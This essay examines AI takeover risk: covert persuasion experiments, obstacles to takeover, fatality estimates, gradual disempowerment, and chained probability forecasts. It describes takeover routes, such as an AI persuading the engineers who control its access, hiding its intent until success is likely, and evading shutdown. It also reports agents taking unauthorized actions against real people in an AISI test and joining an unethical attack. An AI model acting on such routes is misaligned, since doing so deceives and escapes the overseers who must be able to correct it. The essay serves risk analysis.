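To persuade people, an AI also has to get them to talk about the right subject. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) recruited 3,160 people to use a custom-built chatbot. For eight weeks, it covertly argued against some participants' views of universal basic income whenever the topic came up naturally. This shifted support for a concrete proposal by about 1 percentage point, an estimate too uncertain to distinguish from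 zero, whereas one openly persuasive conversation shifted support by 21 points. The covert arguments did have a small effect on a broader index of attitudes.

The main reason is that basic income seldom came up. Even after the researchers added economic news and conversation starters to the platform, 40% of the people in the covert group never saw it mentioned. The gap between 1 and 21 points probably overstates open persuasion's long-run advantage, since Velez and colleagues measured its effect immediately after the conversation, before it could fade.

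Together, the experiments suggest that a chatbot is unlikely to be able to quietly talk a whole population into accepting its rule. But a takeover might require persuading far fewer people. An engineer who works with an AI all day already discusses with it the decisions it would need to influence, such as which systems it may access, so the AI wouldn't have to wait for the topic to come up. On the other hand, giving up a few pence is a far smaller concession than handing over control of a data center, and colleagues or a required second signature can stop one persuaded engineer.

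### Obstacles to a takeover

The most general objection is that intelligence isn't the same as power. The cleverest people seldom run countries, and a genius in a locked cell can do very little. This is a good argument against assuming that an AI would control us just because it was more intelligent than us. But companies connect their AI systems to code, money and customers because this makes the systems useful, so how much power an AI starts with depends largely on what people give it.

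Marcus thinks an AI could win a conflict with humanity but would not inevitably do so, because people could fight back after the first attack. Mowshowitz is confident that Marcus is wrong, but adds that even a large chance of defeat would be reason enough not to build the AI. That may be a good reason for caution, but it doesn't support the claim that defeat is certain. Some analysts worry that a superintelligence could neutralize a country's nuclear weapons by finding hidden submarines and mobile missile launchers or by building a perfect missile defense. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who replies that countries could take countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome.

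Physical production takes time too. A commenter on Mowshowitz's post points out that an AI would run on chips, which are among the most complicated objects people have ever made. Chips wear out, and replacing them takes specialized machines, pure silicon, electricity and the knowledge of perhaps tens of millions of workers. An AI that destroyed this supply chain would destroy itself. The commenter concludes that it would want to control people rather than kill them, so the objection counts more against a quick extinction than against a takeover. Production also stops being an obstacle if companies automate it for profit, because an AI could wait until they had finished.

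Perhaps other AIs could defend humanity. Collier notes that even *AI 2027*, a fairly extreme forecast, predicts several competing AIs that become more capable over years. Harms replies, in Mowshowitz's summary, that having several similarly powerful AIs is more dangerous, because it leaves less margin for error and less ability to invest in safety. The defending AIs would also need to be trustworthy, and they may share the attacker's flaws if developers train them by the same methods.

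In computer security, AI may currently help attackers more than defenders. A senior official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can (Martin 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). In September, attacks had still not risen to match the record number of software fixes. By November the agency was seeing "a marked rise" (Martin 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*), but the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, so better routine security would still stop many of them. Defenders also have a lasting advantage because they own the machines and can turn them off.

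A failed early attempt to take control might not prompt a general shutdown in time. Sienicki and Sienicki doubt that a simple off switch would be enough, because an AI may run in many places, people may depend on it, and they may not notice the danger soon enough.

So far, early failures have prompted a much narrower response. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a July 2026 test in which agents had access to the open internet. In 10 of 122 runs, an agent took unauthorized action against real people or organizations. AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers and contained the incident about an hour after discovering what had happened. That summer, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta also reached real systems during security tests. None of this stopped the development of more capable models, and by December OpenAI had GPT-6.2 Astra. But these agents weren't trying to take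 over the world, and people might react far more strongly to one that was. A capable AI might also realize that a failed attempt would expose it, and wait until it was likely to succeed. The attempts that serve as warnings would then come mostly from weaker or more reckless systems.

### Sudden or gradual growth

All these obstacles depend on how quickly AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If this takes years, people can restrict what AI may access, build defenses with the help of slightly weaker systems, and learn from failures. If it takes days, the first AI capable of a takeover may face no other AI near its level, and earlier systems would have been too weak to attempt anything that could have served as a warning.

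Production only partly fits this pattern. A superintelligence that emerged suddenly would still depend on existing factories, so it would need human workers or a drastic shortcut, such as the tiny molecular machines in Yudkowsky and Soares's story. A gradual rise gives people more time to prepare, but also more time to build automated factories that an AI could later use without human workers.

Collier argues that Yudkowsky and Soares's argument depends on a sudden jump in AI capabilities. They warn that humanity "only gets one shot at the real test", meaning one chance to align a superintelligence. That would be true if the superintelligence were so different from earlier systems that people could learn almost nothing about it by studying them. If progress is continuous, even if it is fast, there will be more than one chance. Collier says they spend only two sentences on why a jump is likely.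 Yudkowsky once predicted that AI would pass from the level of a village idiot to that of Einstein in almost no time, but it has spent a good while in between.

Yudkowsky told Collier that his arguments don't depend on a jump. Mowshowitz agrees, and points out that the AI in the book's story doesn't make one. He thinks even the present pace is so fast that people effectively get one try, after many clear warnings that they are already ignoring. Harms grants that people will learn a lot from present systems, but thinks it won't be nearly enough. The AI safety researcher Jeffrey Ladish also believes Collier misread the book, but he agrees with her that the prediction about Einstein was wrong. This gives him some hope, because AIs that aren't yet strongly superhuman might help with the research needed to control their successors.

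Collier seems right that disaster is nearly certain only if AI capability makes something like a jump. If the last AI that couldn't take over is almost as capable as the first one that could, people should learn a good deal about the later AI from the earlier one's mistakes. But steady progress in general ability can still produce abrupt changes in what an AI can accomplish. On two kinds of short task in Irregular's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol had already scored 94% and 85%, and GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on both. But on Zero Energy, Sol always failed, while Astra always succeeded.

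Small improvements in reliability at each step can greatly raise an AI's chance of completing a long task. Suppose an attack has 50 steps and all of them must work. An AI that gets each step right 90% of the time will succeed in about one attempt in 200, since 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005. At 99% per step, it will succeed in about 60% of attempts, since 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605. Real attackers can often retry a failed step, so the change may be less abrupt, but an AI that fails every time may still be only one version away from one that usually succeeds.

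Sienicki and Sienicki express the race between AI and safeguards as a gap:

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

C_AI is what AI systems can do at time t, and C_control is people's capacity to understand, monitor and stop them. The gap between them widens whenever C_AI grows faster than C_control. Neither has an agreed unit of measurement. A widening gap isn't dangerous as long as the safeguards have enough margin.

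Suppose governments need a year to turn a warning into a working safeguard. If the length of the tasks that AI can complete doubles every four months, it will grow eightfold in that year; if it doubles every two years, it will grow by about 40%. Mowshowitz expects the period between ordinary and superhuman ability to last years rather than decades, and thinks that even months would be valuable if people used them well. At the faster rate, though, a safeguard designed for the AI that prompted the warning would have to work on a much more capable one by the time it was ready.

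## Extinction, mass killing or loss of control

A takeover would let AIs decide whether people live, but it isn't obvious that they would kill anyone. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organization Redwood Research guesses that if misaligned AIs take over, extinction is about 25% likely and the expected death toll is about half of the people now living.

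With 8 billion people alive, an expected death rate of 50% means 4 billion expected deaths. The figure would be the same whether AIs killed everyone in half of all futures and nobody in the rest, or killed half of all people in every future. Greenblatt calls his notes low-effort and the subject very speculative. His figures all assume a takeover and don't include the probability of one.

He defines extinction as every human being dead within 300 years of the takeover and because of it. He also counts as death any change an AI makes to people without their informed consent, if they would consider it as bad as death or if it turns them into someone very different. If an AI rewired everyone's brain to approve of the AI, he would count them all as dead. He counts uploading (copying a person's brain into a computer) as death only if that person would object to it on reflection. He wouldn't call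 it extinction if humanity made an informed choice to die out. He thinks mass rewiring is unlikely, so these refinements probably change his total very little.

### Three causes of death

AIs might kill people to take power or keep it. A weaker AI would have more reason to do this, because billions of living opponents would be a greater obstacle to it. Failed takeover attempts could also kill many people. But an AI that still needed human allies might have a reason to kill fewer.

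After the takeover, the AIs might expand industry so fast that they boil the oceans or take the biosphere apart for energy and materials. Greenblatt thinks this would kill everyone unless the AIs had some reason to prevent it. Finally, an AI might want to kill people, or to do something to them that amounts to killing them. Humans feature heavily in training, so an AI could end up with odd preferences about them in particular. He considers this unlikely, partly because an AI that reflected on its goals would probably settle on less specific ones.

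| Cause | Chance of extinction | Wider toll |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | A large share of people die in about 25% of cases |
| The takeover itself | 5% | About 25% of people die in expectation |
| Active hostility | 4% | Many people die in about 8% of cases |

The extinction figures add up to 24%, which Greenblatt rounds to 25%. Strictly, his figures for the takeover itself apply only where industrial expansion doesn't cause extinction, so the 5% contributes slightly over 4 points and the total is nearer 23%. The inputs are too rough for this to matter. In the other 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die from all causes combined:

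Expected share of people killed = 0.25 × 100% + 0.75 × 35% ≈ 51%

Most of the extinction risk in this estimate comes from deaths as a side effect. Genocide, either to gain power or as an end in itself, accounts for 9 of the 24 points. Proof that an AI was not hostile to people would remove only the 4 points for hostility.

### The price of sparing humanity

The 15% for industrial expansion would be far higher if saving people took a large share of the AIs' resources. Greenblatt estimates that keeping people alive would delay the expansion by probably less than a month, and very likely less than a year. The AIs would lose some resources during the delay because the expansion of the universe carries galaxies out of reach, but he thinks the loss would be well under a billionth of what they could eventually control. Keeping people only as uploads might use a trillionth. Preserving the Earth's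 environment would use more than keeping people alive in shelters, though probably still less than a billionth. An AI with very little concern for humanity might therefore keep people alive but destroy the biosphere.

Nate Soares, who later co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argued in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023) that an AI with no concern for people would kill everyone. Living things contain energy that an AI could use, and it could take that energy as well as the sun's. If it surrounded the sun with machines to collect its light, the Earth would freeze and everyone would die, even if the AI never attacked them. People could also build a second superintelligence that might rival the first, and Soares thinks killing them would be easier than watching them forever. When cars made horses economically useless, the number of horses fell dramatically, and the rest survived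 because some people liked having them around.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied in the comments that Soares had ignored how little an AI would gain from killing humanity. He put the gain at between a billionth and a trillionth of the AI's resources. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people spend far more on protecting nature, or on respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. Christiano also thought an advanced civilization could make itself almost perfectly safe from humans with less than a trillionth of its resources. If so, the fear that humans might build a rival would matter mainly to AIs that had not yet fully secured power.

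Soares replied that his post was only about a completely indifferent AI. Greenblatt and Christiano don't dispute that such an AI would probably kill everyone, but they disagree with Soares about how likely complete indifference is. Soares thinks making an extremely capable AI care even a tiny bit is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem.

### Would slight concern be enough?

Greenblatt estimates about an 85% chance that the AIs would have at least a small motive to keep people alive. They might care a little about people themselves, or someone else might reward them for sparing us. Aliens they met later might offer something in exchange for living humans. People who had kept control of their own AIs, somewhere beyond any possible contact, might simulate AIs that believed they had taken over, and reward those that spared their makers. An AI that couldn't rule out being in such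 a simulation would have a small reason to spare humans.

He gives a 20% chance that a small motive wouldn't be enough, which leaves people safe from industrial expansion in about 70% of cases:

P(small motive exists and suffices) ≈ 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68

The odds improve slightly because there is perhaps a 30% chance that the AIs would care much more than this, and because some AIs might not want to expand quickly.

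One critical reader of his notes accepted the reasoning but put the chance of even slight concern at no more than 10–15%. Most of that came from possible trade with aliens, and only about 1% from the AI's own preferences. If the chance is 12% rather than 85%, slight concern would save people in about one case in ten instead of seven in ten. The reader argued that training that instilled real concern for people would probably have prevented the takeover too. Any slight concern left over, in the reader's view, would more likely lead the AI to create crude simulated humans who praise it all day.

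The same reader described the kind of preference that would save people. An AI might score each killing at −1, a star that humans get to use at +10, and a star it uses itself at +1,000. It would consider killing 8 billion people as bad as losing 8 million stars, so it would delay its expansion to avoid killing them. But because it values its own use of a star a hundred times more than human use, it would never give people a star of their own, and they would survive but get almost nothing else.

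Soares finds it fairly plausible that an AI would care a tiny bit about "something kinda like humans", but he expects that this wouldn't save anyone, because the AI would replace people with versions it liked better. He compares the AI to humans who protect the environment but would change it to end the suffering of wild animals.

People disagree about whether today's language models already show concern for humans. One commenter told Soares that the models seem to care more than a little, and that much of the pessimistic writing on human values predates them. Soares replied that a model can predict how a caring person would sound without caring itself. The behavior of the agents that knowingly joined an unethical attack on Hugging Face supports his distinction, but those agents would have lost their scores by holding back. Greenblatt's argument requires only that an AI care enough to spare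 people when it would give up almost nothing by doing so, and the attack didn't test that.

Even an AI that really cared about people might not spare them if doing so took more than a tiny sacrifice. An impatient AI might regard a month's delay as a serious loss, and several AIs might be competing so fiercely that none could risk slowing down. Christiano thinks conflict between AIs is the most likely reason humanity would die after a takeover. A few days' head start could win a war for one AI, even though it would gain almost nothing for the AIs as a group. Greenblatt adds that an AI might never get around to saving people, since human organizations rarely do a good job on extremely minor priorities, even ones that need few resources.

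None of these probabilities comes from data, and people revise them easily. A commenter on Soares's post first gave a 50% chance that AIs would kill more than 99% of people after a takeover, and later lowered the estimate to about 20%.

### Few deaths or nearly everyone

Greenblatt's estimate includes many futures in which a large part of humanity dies and the rest live on. Levin thinks such futures are rare. He argues that people who saw that the AI was about to boil the oceans would fight back desperately, and either they would defeat it in time or it would exterminate them to remove the threat. Billions would die as a side effect while others survived only if the AI cared enough about people to choose a takeover without killing, but too little to mind the deaths that followed.

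Levin also argues that defenses tend to hold until they suddenly collapse. Hospitals keep deaths low in a pandemic until they are overwhelmed, and an army can protect civilians from a genocidal enemy until it loses. Similarly, most airliner accidents kill nobody, but about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board.

Levin's overall forecast, which includes futures without any takeover, has three parts:

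- a 29% chance of extinction, or of a tiny remnant living as if in a zoo
- an 8% chance that a superintelligence kills between 1% and 99% of people
- a 63% chance that it kills fewer than 1%

If a takeover happens, Levin expects about 89% of people to die. This is the only one of Levin's figures that is comparable with Greenblatt's 50%. It isn't the probability of extinction, because it includes futures in which some people survive.

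The point about resistance is a good objection to any story in which people wait quietly for the heat to kill them. It is weaker against an AI that already has effectively all power, since such an AI could stop a rebellion by taking away people's weapons and machines. The airliner comparison fits an overheated climate, which would affect everyone on Earth as a crash affects everyone on a plane. It fits a war or an engineered disease less well, because either could miss some places. Levin's last argument is that AIs may not calculate so rationally. When present systems defy people, they have often lapsed into a confused or malicious persona, and an AI in that state might not notice how little it would lose by sparing people.

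### Losing control without a fight

People could also lose power without any AI seizing it. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and because these systems need people to do the work. AI could remove this need for human work, which is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

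In the United States, consumers account for about 70% of spending, and workers have received about 60% of national income for over a century. Most people have money to spend because somebody needs their work. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved to other jobs. An AI that could do nearly all mental work would compete for those jobs too. Companies that insisted on close human oversight would lose business to companies that didn't, so even owners who disliked the change would feel pressure to go along with it.

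Governments depend on people for taxes, officials and soldiers. A ruler who treats the population badly enough risks a revolt, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues compare a future government funded by AI profits with today's "rentier states", which are funded mostly by oil or similar income. Such states hardly need to tax their citizens, so they have less reason to listen to them. A state with automated police and surveillance could also stop protests before they became a threat.

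Culture is the least familiar part of the argument. Ideas can spread even if they harm the people who hold them, but an idea that destroys all its followers stops spreading. If AIs also wrote, passed on and consumed most of the culture, such an idea could keep spreading after its human followers were gone. Sydney, the jealous Bing persona, is a small example of an idea that machines help to spread. Users posted its conversations online, where they became part of the training data for later models, and a few lines of prompting can now make models from other companies behave like Sydney.

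Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one system to correct another would only move the problem. If the state taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, for instance, people would have money again, but they would depend on the government for it, while the government would no longer depend on them.

In the milder version of this future, people stay comfortable or even become much richer, but gradually lose nearly all their influence. In the harsher version, AIs outbid them for land, energy and raw materials until they can't afford necessities, which could end in extinction even if nobody attacks them. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Mowshowitz calls handing control to AIs under competitive pressure the default outcome and expects it to end in human extinction. That is a much stronger claim than Kulveit and colleagues make, and it also assumes that nobody keeps even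 the tiny fraction of resources needed to feed people.

### Why people might stop it

Tom Davidson, who studies the effects of advanced AI, thinks this story is convincing only if it includes either misaligned AIs or a small group that seizes power. He argues that if AIs faithfully served their owners, people could live on investments instead of wages and have AIs manage their money as skillfully as anyone else's. Defenders of the paper answer that this would make people more vulnerable, because someone who lives entirely on investments depends on the state to keep protecting those investments, while a worker who loses her savings can still earn a living.

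David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, concedes that aligning AI with its designers' intentions might be enough, since an AI that truly served someone would help them avoid a ruinous race. But he worries that such races will be hard to avoid anyway, because competition happens on so many levels at once.

In one exchange about the paper, a critic used a numerical example to show how caution could hurt a company's chances. Two AI companies compete, and each is equally likely to be ahead, by anything up to three months. One company only wants its AIs to win. The other wants its people to stay in charge, so it spends an extra month on alignment, which works half the time. The delay cuts its chance of finishing first from 1/2 to 1/3, so its chance of finishing first with people in control is 1/6. That is a large disadvantage, but the critic thought the company would face it only once. From then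 on, its AIs could compete as hard as any others and still defer to people. A defender of the paper expected safety to remain a disadvantage. If each new generation of AI required another month's delay, the careful company would almost certainly lose.

Davidson also argues, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, that people can respond to a slow danger as it unfolds, when they will understand it better and have powerful AIs to help them. He thinks refusing to hand control to aligned AI could be a grave mistake, because it might make better decisions than human leaders and so increase people's effective control over what happens.

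Kulveit has used the British monarchy to show how someone can keep a formal position but lose the real power that came with it. Officials still collect taxes in the King's name, but the King no longer decides what they collect or how to spend it. A critic objected that this was hardly a quiet process, since Charles I was beheaded, Parliament drove out James II, and the American colonies fought a war. The kings did resist, as the critic says, but they still lost their power, which supports Kulveit's point.

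In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that Kulveit and colleagues leave out this kind of conflict, describing changes that reinforce one another but no reactions that would slow them down. People act on what they expect, as when customers who fear that a bank will fail withdraw their money and cause it to fail. The expectation of very powerful AI could therefore set off mass movements and political upheaval before the AI exists.

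Jedlička is probably right that people would resist losing power. But strikes and mutinies work because somebody needs the workers and soldiers. Resistance would be most likely to succeed early on, when AI might still be making most people richer and the reasons to resist would look weakest. Waiting, as Davidson suggests, is therefore risky, because people might not fully understand the danger until they could no longer do anything about it.

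### Living well without deciding

Some forms of disempowerment would be miserable, but others might be pleasant. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, distinguishes three things that AIs could do to people:

- **Domination:** AIs hold illegitimate power over people. A basketball coach also has power over the team, but the players agree to it and it serves their interests.
- **Incapacitation:** people lose the ability to build good lives, for example because they can't get food or shelter.
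- **Disenfranchisement:** AIs, rather than people, decide how civilization develops.

Bales, a philosopher at Oxford, doubts that powerful AIs would automatically cause extinction, mass killing or loss of control, since one party can have power without taking it from another. He argues that an AI would have reason to dominate people only if it was strong enough to overpower them but still needed their labor or feared their resistance. Even then, it might do better by trading with them, because people might retaliate against force. An AI with modest goals would have little use for control over civilization. The most radical outcomes require AIs with nearly unlimited ambitions and the means to pursue them, and Bales finds the existing arguments for expecting such AIs speculative.

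He also describes how people could be disenfranchised without suffering. In this scenario, humanity keeps most of the Earth's resources and runs a flourishing society, while AIs take the rest of the Milky Way and build a civilization there. AIs might agree to this because they cared slightly about people, or because people had weapons that would make AIs lose more than they gained by seizing the Earth.

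Bales mostly leaves aside how bad disenfranchisement would be. The most practical worry is that it would make people less safe, because today many of the decisions that affect humanity's survival are made by people who want it to survive. Without that protection, people could live well only as long as the AIs allowed it. Kulveit and colleagues compare people in the worst case to cattle on an industrial farm, which depend for food and shelter on systems they neither understand nor influence.

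People would also lose the ability to change course. Even if they were well fed, they could discover that their society had treated someone unjustly, or that they wanted something new, and be unable to do anything about it. Some philosophers add that it is bad to live at another's mercy even if the master is kind and never interferes.

If humanity lost control to a superintelligence, an ordinary person's day might hardly change. Most people already have almost no influence over the course of civilization, and many live happily. But humanity would lose the power people have together. Voters, for example, can remove a bad government even though one vote almost never decides an election.

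Human control isn't always worth keeping. Bales notes that it matters whether the AIs replace a democracy or a cruel dictator. If the AIs had moral status and greatly outnumbered people, it might be fair for them to have more say. He points out that this fairness wouldn't make creating them a good idea, because people can choose beforehand whether to put themselves in that position.

How much humanity would lose in the Milky Way case also depends on what the AIs did with the galaxy and on what people ought to want from it. For someone who wants only that people live freely and well on Earth, the loss might be slight. But if morality requires people to do as much good as they can with everything within reach, they would have lost nearly all their chances to do good.

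## Multiplying the conditional probabilities

For a superintelligence to take over, someone has to build it, it has to be misaligned, it has to try to take control, and people have to fail to stop it. A forecaster can estimate how likely each step is and multiply the estimates to get the probability that they all happen. Mathematicians call the rule for this the chain rule. For three steps it is:

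P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

The rule follows from the definition of conditional probability and works for any number of steps, but it is easy to misuse. To estimate the probability of C given A and B, a forecaster has to imagine a world in which A and B have already happened, and that world may look very different from the present one. Suppose a traveler has booked two flights on a winter day, each with a 10% chance of cancellation. If the cancellations were independent, the chance of losing both flights would be 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. But a snowstorm grounds many flights at once. If the second flight is cancelled 70% of the time when the first is, the chance of losing both is 0.1 × 0.7 = 7%.

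### A six-step estimate from 2021

Carlsmith applied the rule in April 2021, when he worked at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds research on AI risk. He estimated the probability that misaligned, power-seeking AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. The AI in his argument must outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as hacking, strategy or persuasion, but it doesn't have to be a superintelligence. It must also make and carry out plans, and understand what it could gain from power over people.

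| Premise (by 2070) | Probability, given the premises above | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Aligned ones are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
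| This power-seeking permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5% and said he might add a percentage point or two for disasters that don't fit all six premises. He gave the alignment premise only 40% because an AI can behave well without perfect goals, as long as it avoids seeking power in the situations it actually meets. He thought that penalizing visible power-seeking in training might help a lot with this. He also gave 40% to the step from $1 trillion of damage to full disempowerment. That much damage is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and people might still respond effectively, although the situation would look dire by then.

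He called these numbers subjective and unstable. When he used low and high values for the premises, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% with his mood. In May 2022 he raised the total to more than 10%, but gave no new figures for the individual premises.

The 2021 figures are out of date. AI can already out-argue elite debaters and break into a hardened test network, and companies compete to sell agents that carry out long tasks. A forecaster today might therefore put both the possibility of such systems and the incentives to build them close to 100%. Changing only those two figures would make the total 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 10%. The other four should be revised too. When Carlsmith gave alignment 40%, he noted that 50 years is a long time to make progress, and researchers will have had less time if dangerous systems arrive much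 sooner.

### Five chances to avoid disaster

Adelstein made a similar calculation in 2025. He listed five things that could prevent a misaligned AI from killing or disempowering everyone, and estimated how likely each is if the others don't work out:

- nobody builds superintelligent agents (10%)
- training with roughly present methods avoids catastrophic misalignment (70%)
- more sophisticated methods solve alignment (70%)
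- people shut the AI down after near misses (60%)
- the AI isn't able to kill or disempower everyone (20%)

A catastrophe requires all five to fail, so he multiplied the chances of failure:

0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 ≈ 0.026

This is 2.6%, or about 1 in 39. It includes Adelstein's 0.9 probability that somebody builds a superintelligence. If somebody does, the figure rises to 2.9%. Both figures cover only misalignment. He puts roughly another 8% on AI leading to extinction or permanent disempowerment in other ways, so misalignment is the smaller part of the danger he sees.

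Adelstein also used the method to argue against the near-certainty of Yudkowsky and Soares. Even if each of the five steps has a 90% probability, the product is only 0.9⁵ ≈ 59%, and at 80% it is 0.8⁵ ≈ 33%. To reach 95%, someone who accepted his list would need to be about 99% sure of every step. But his own result is just as sensitive to the probabilities chosen. If he put the chance of failure at 60% instead of 30% for both alignment steps, his total would quadruple to about 10%.

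Some of the futures in the 2.6% leave people alive without power. Multiplying by Greenblatt's guess that a takeover leads to extinction 25% of the time gives a rough probability of extinction:

P(extinction from misaligned AI) ≈ 0.026 × 0.25 ≈ 0.0065

That is about 1 in 150. Someone who expected extinction in 90% of takeovers would get 2.3%. The last factor has to describe the world that the earlier steps lead to, so borrowing it from a different forecaster is risky. For his 25%, Greenblatt assumes that the AIs would probably have at least a small motive to keep people alive. That may be too hopeful for a world in which both ordinary training and more sophisticated alignment methods have failed.

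### Survival stories

The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, developed the same approach more systematically. They start with a two-premise argument: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. If humanity survives, one of these premises must fail, and they describe four ways this could happen:

- **Technical plateau:** scientific barriers keep AI from becoming powerful enough to be a threat.
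- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research that would make it so powerful.
- **Alignment:** extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals keep it from destroying people.
- **Oversight:** people can reliably detect and disable any AI that has the goal of destroying them.

They compare the four to slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, but a disaster gets through only if the holes line up. The probability of destruction is the chance that technical plateau fails, times the chance that cultural plateau fails given that, and so on. They worked the sum for several imaginary forecasters, whose chances of success for each story all assume that the earlier stories have failed:

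| Forecaster | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | AI destroys humanity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The strong optimist gives each story nine times the pessimist's chance of success, and so gets a probability of destruction 6,561 times lower. For a forecaster who gives each story a 5% to 25% chance of success, the paper gives a range of roughly 24% to 81% for the probability of destruction. The lower end should be 32%, since 0.75⁴ ≈ 0.316.

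Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the risk is probably at least 5%, which is also the median answer of 1,321 AI researchers quoted in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026). Cappelen and colleagues argue that an estimate below 5% takes a lot of confidence. Suppose the two plateaus together have an 80% chance of saving humanity. To keep the total risk under 5%, alignment and oversight must then succeed more than 75% of the time in the remaining 20% of futures. Adelstein would easily accept this, since his figures imply a 97% chance that people survive even if somebody builds a superintelligence. Whether it is reasonable to expect that much success depends on the evidence about alignment and oversight.

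Cappelen and colleagues' reasons for doubting oversight depend heavily on the period they chose, a few thousand years. Small risks accumulate over that long. Suppose oversight that hasn't yet failed has a constant 0.1% chance of failing each year. Its chance of lasting 1,000 years is then 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 37%, and its chance of lasting 3,000 is about 5%. Cappelen and colleagues add that success may not last, because researchers with safe systems will be tempted to build more powerful ones. But the yearly risk might also fall as people and AIs get better at safety. If it started at 0.1% and halved every century, oversight would have about an 82% chance of never failing.

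Their totals aren't directly comparable with Carlsmith's, which only cover the period up to 2070. They also use a different definition of survival, under which humanity fails to survive if it goes extinct, shrinks drastically for thousands of years, or becomes so dominated that people can no longer make meaningful choices. A future in which AIs hold political power but leave people free in their private lives counts as survival, although many people would call it disempowerment.

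### Do more steps mean a lower answer?

Yudkowsky and others have criticized this kind of reasoning as a "multiple-stage fallacy". Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* describes it as listing many stages on the way to an outcome, giving each a probability, and multiplying them to get a small number. The standard example is the statistician Nate Silver's list of six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the 2016 Republican nomination. After Trump had passed four, Silver's figures implied at most a 25% chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets gave 74%. Yudkowsky, quoted in Jeff Kaufman's *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), suggests that Silver had estimated the later stages without imagining a world in which Trump had already passed the earlier ones.

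Carlsmith grants that people may not fully imagine that the earlier premises are true when they judge a later one, that they hesitate to give any premise a very high probability, and that the conclusion might be true even if a premise is false. The hesitation alone can make the final estimate much too low. A forecaster who never gives a premise more than 80% can't get more than 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 11% from a ten-step chain, however good the evidence is.

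But a single overall guess can hide how many things have to happen. Carlsmith argued in the discussion of his *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* that giving up on breaking claims into parts is no solution. As a check, he reduced his argument to three premises. He gave 65% to powerful systems becoming possible, 35% to the alignment problem, and 20% to misaligned systems then causing an existential catastrophe. The product is again about 5%. This is a weak test, since he already knew his six-step answer and tried to be consistent with it.

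In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares (2021) agreed that the risk was at least 5% but thought that number was much too low. His own figures for essentially the same three premises were 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to about 77%. He expects civilization to respond so incompetently that people could fail even if alignment weren't especially hard. He also expects few useful warnings, because only a narrow range of AIs would be capable enough to cause a major disaster but weak enough for people to correct it.

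The two totals differ by a factor of about 17, even though both chains have three steps. The estimates differ by a factor of only 1.3 on whether powerful systems will be possible, 2.7 on alignment, and almost 5 on the final step from misaligned systems to catastrophe. A chain is useful mainly because it lets readers see which steps account for the difference. Two people who compared only their totals, 5% and 77%, might have argued about how soon AI would arrive, when they mostly disagreed about how well people would cope with it.

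Soares also thinks survival requires many things to go right. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, contrasts Carlsmith's model, in which six conditions must all hold for a catastrophe, with Soares's, in which any one of several failures would be enough. If a catastrophe requires five things to go wrong and each is 80% likely to do so, its probability is 33%. If survival instead requires five things to go right, each with an 80% chance, the probability of catastrophe is 67%. Which model is right depends on the situation. If one working off switch can stop an AI, several independent switches make people safer. If ten companies each build a superintelligence and a single misaligned one could take over, all ten have to be aligned.

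### When safeguards fail together

The moderate optimist's 6.25% can go badly wrong if the four figures of 50% aren't really conditional. Imagine a forecaster who doesn't know whether controlling AI is hard or easy, and thinks the two equally likely. If it is hard, each survival story has the pessimist's 10% chance of success. If it is easy, each has the strong optimist's 90%. Considered on its own, each story then has a 50% chance, and multiplying four failures at 50% gives 6.25%. But AI destroys humanity in 65.61% of the hard worlds and 0.01% of the easy ones, so the correct probability is:

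0.5 × 0.6561 + 0.5 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.33

The chain rule gives the same answer if the forecaster uses it properly. Once one story has failed, the world is probably one of the hard ones, so the next story's chance of failing is 82%, not 50%. For the last two it is about 89% and 90%:

0.50 × 0.82 × 0.89 × 0.90 ≈ 0.33

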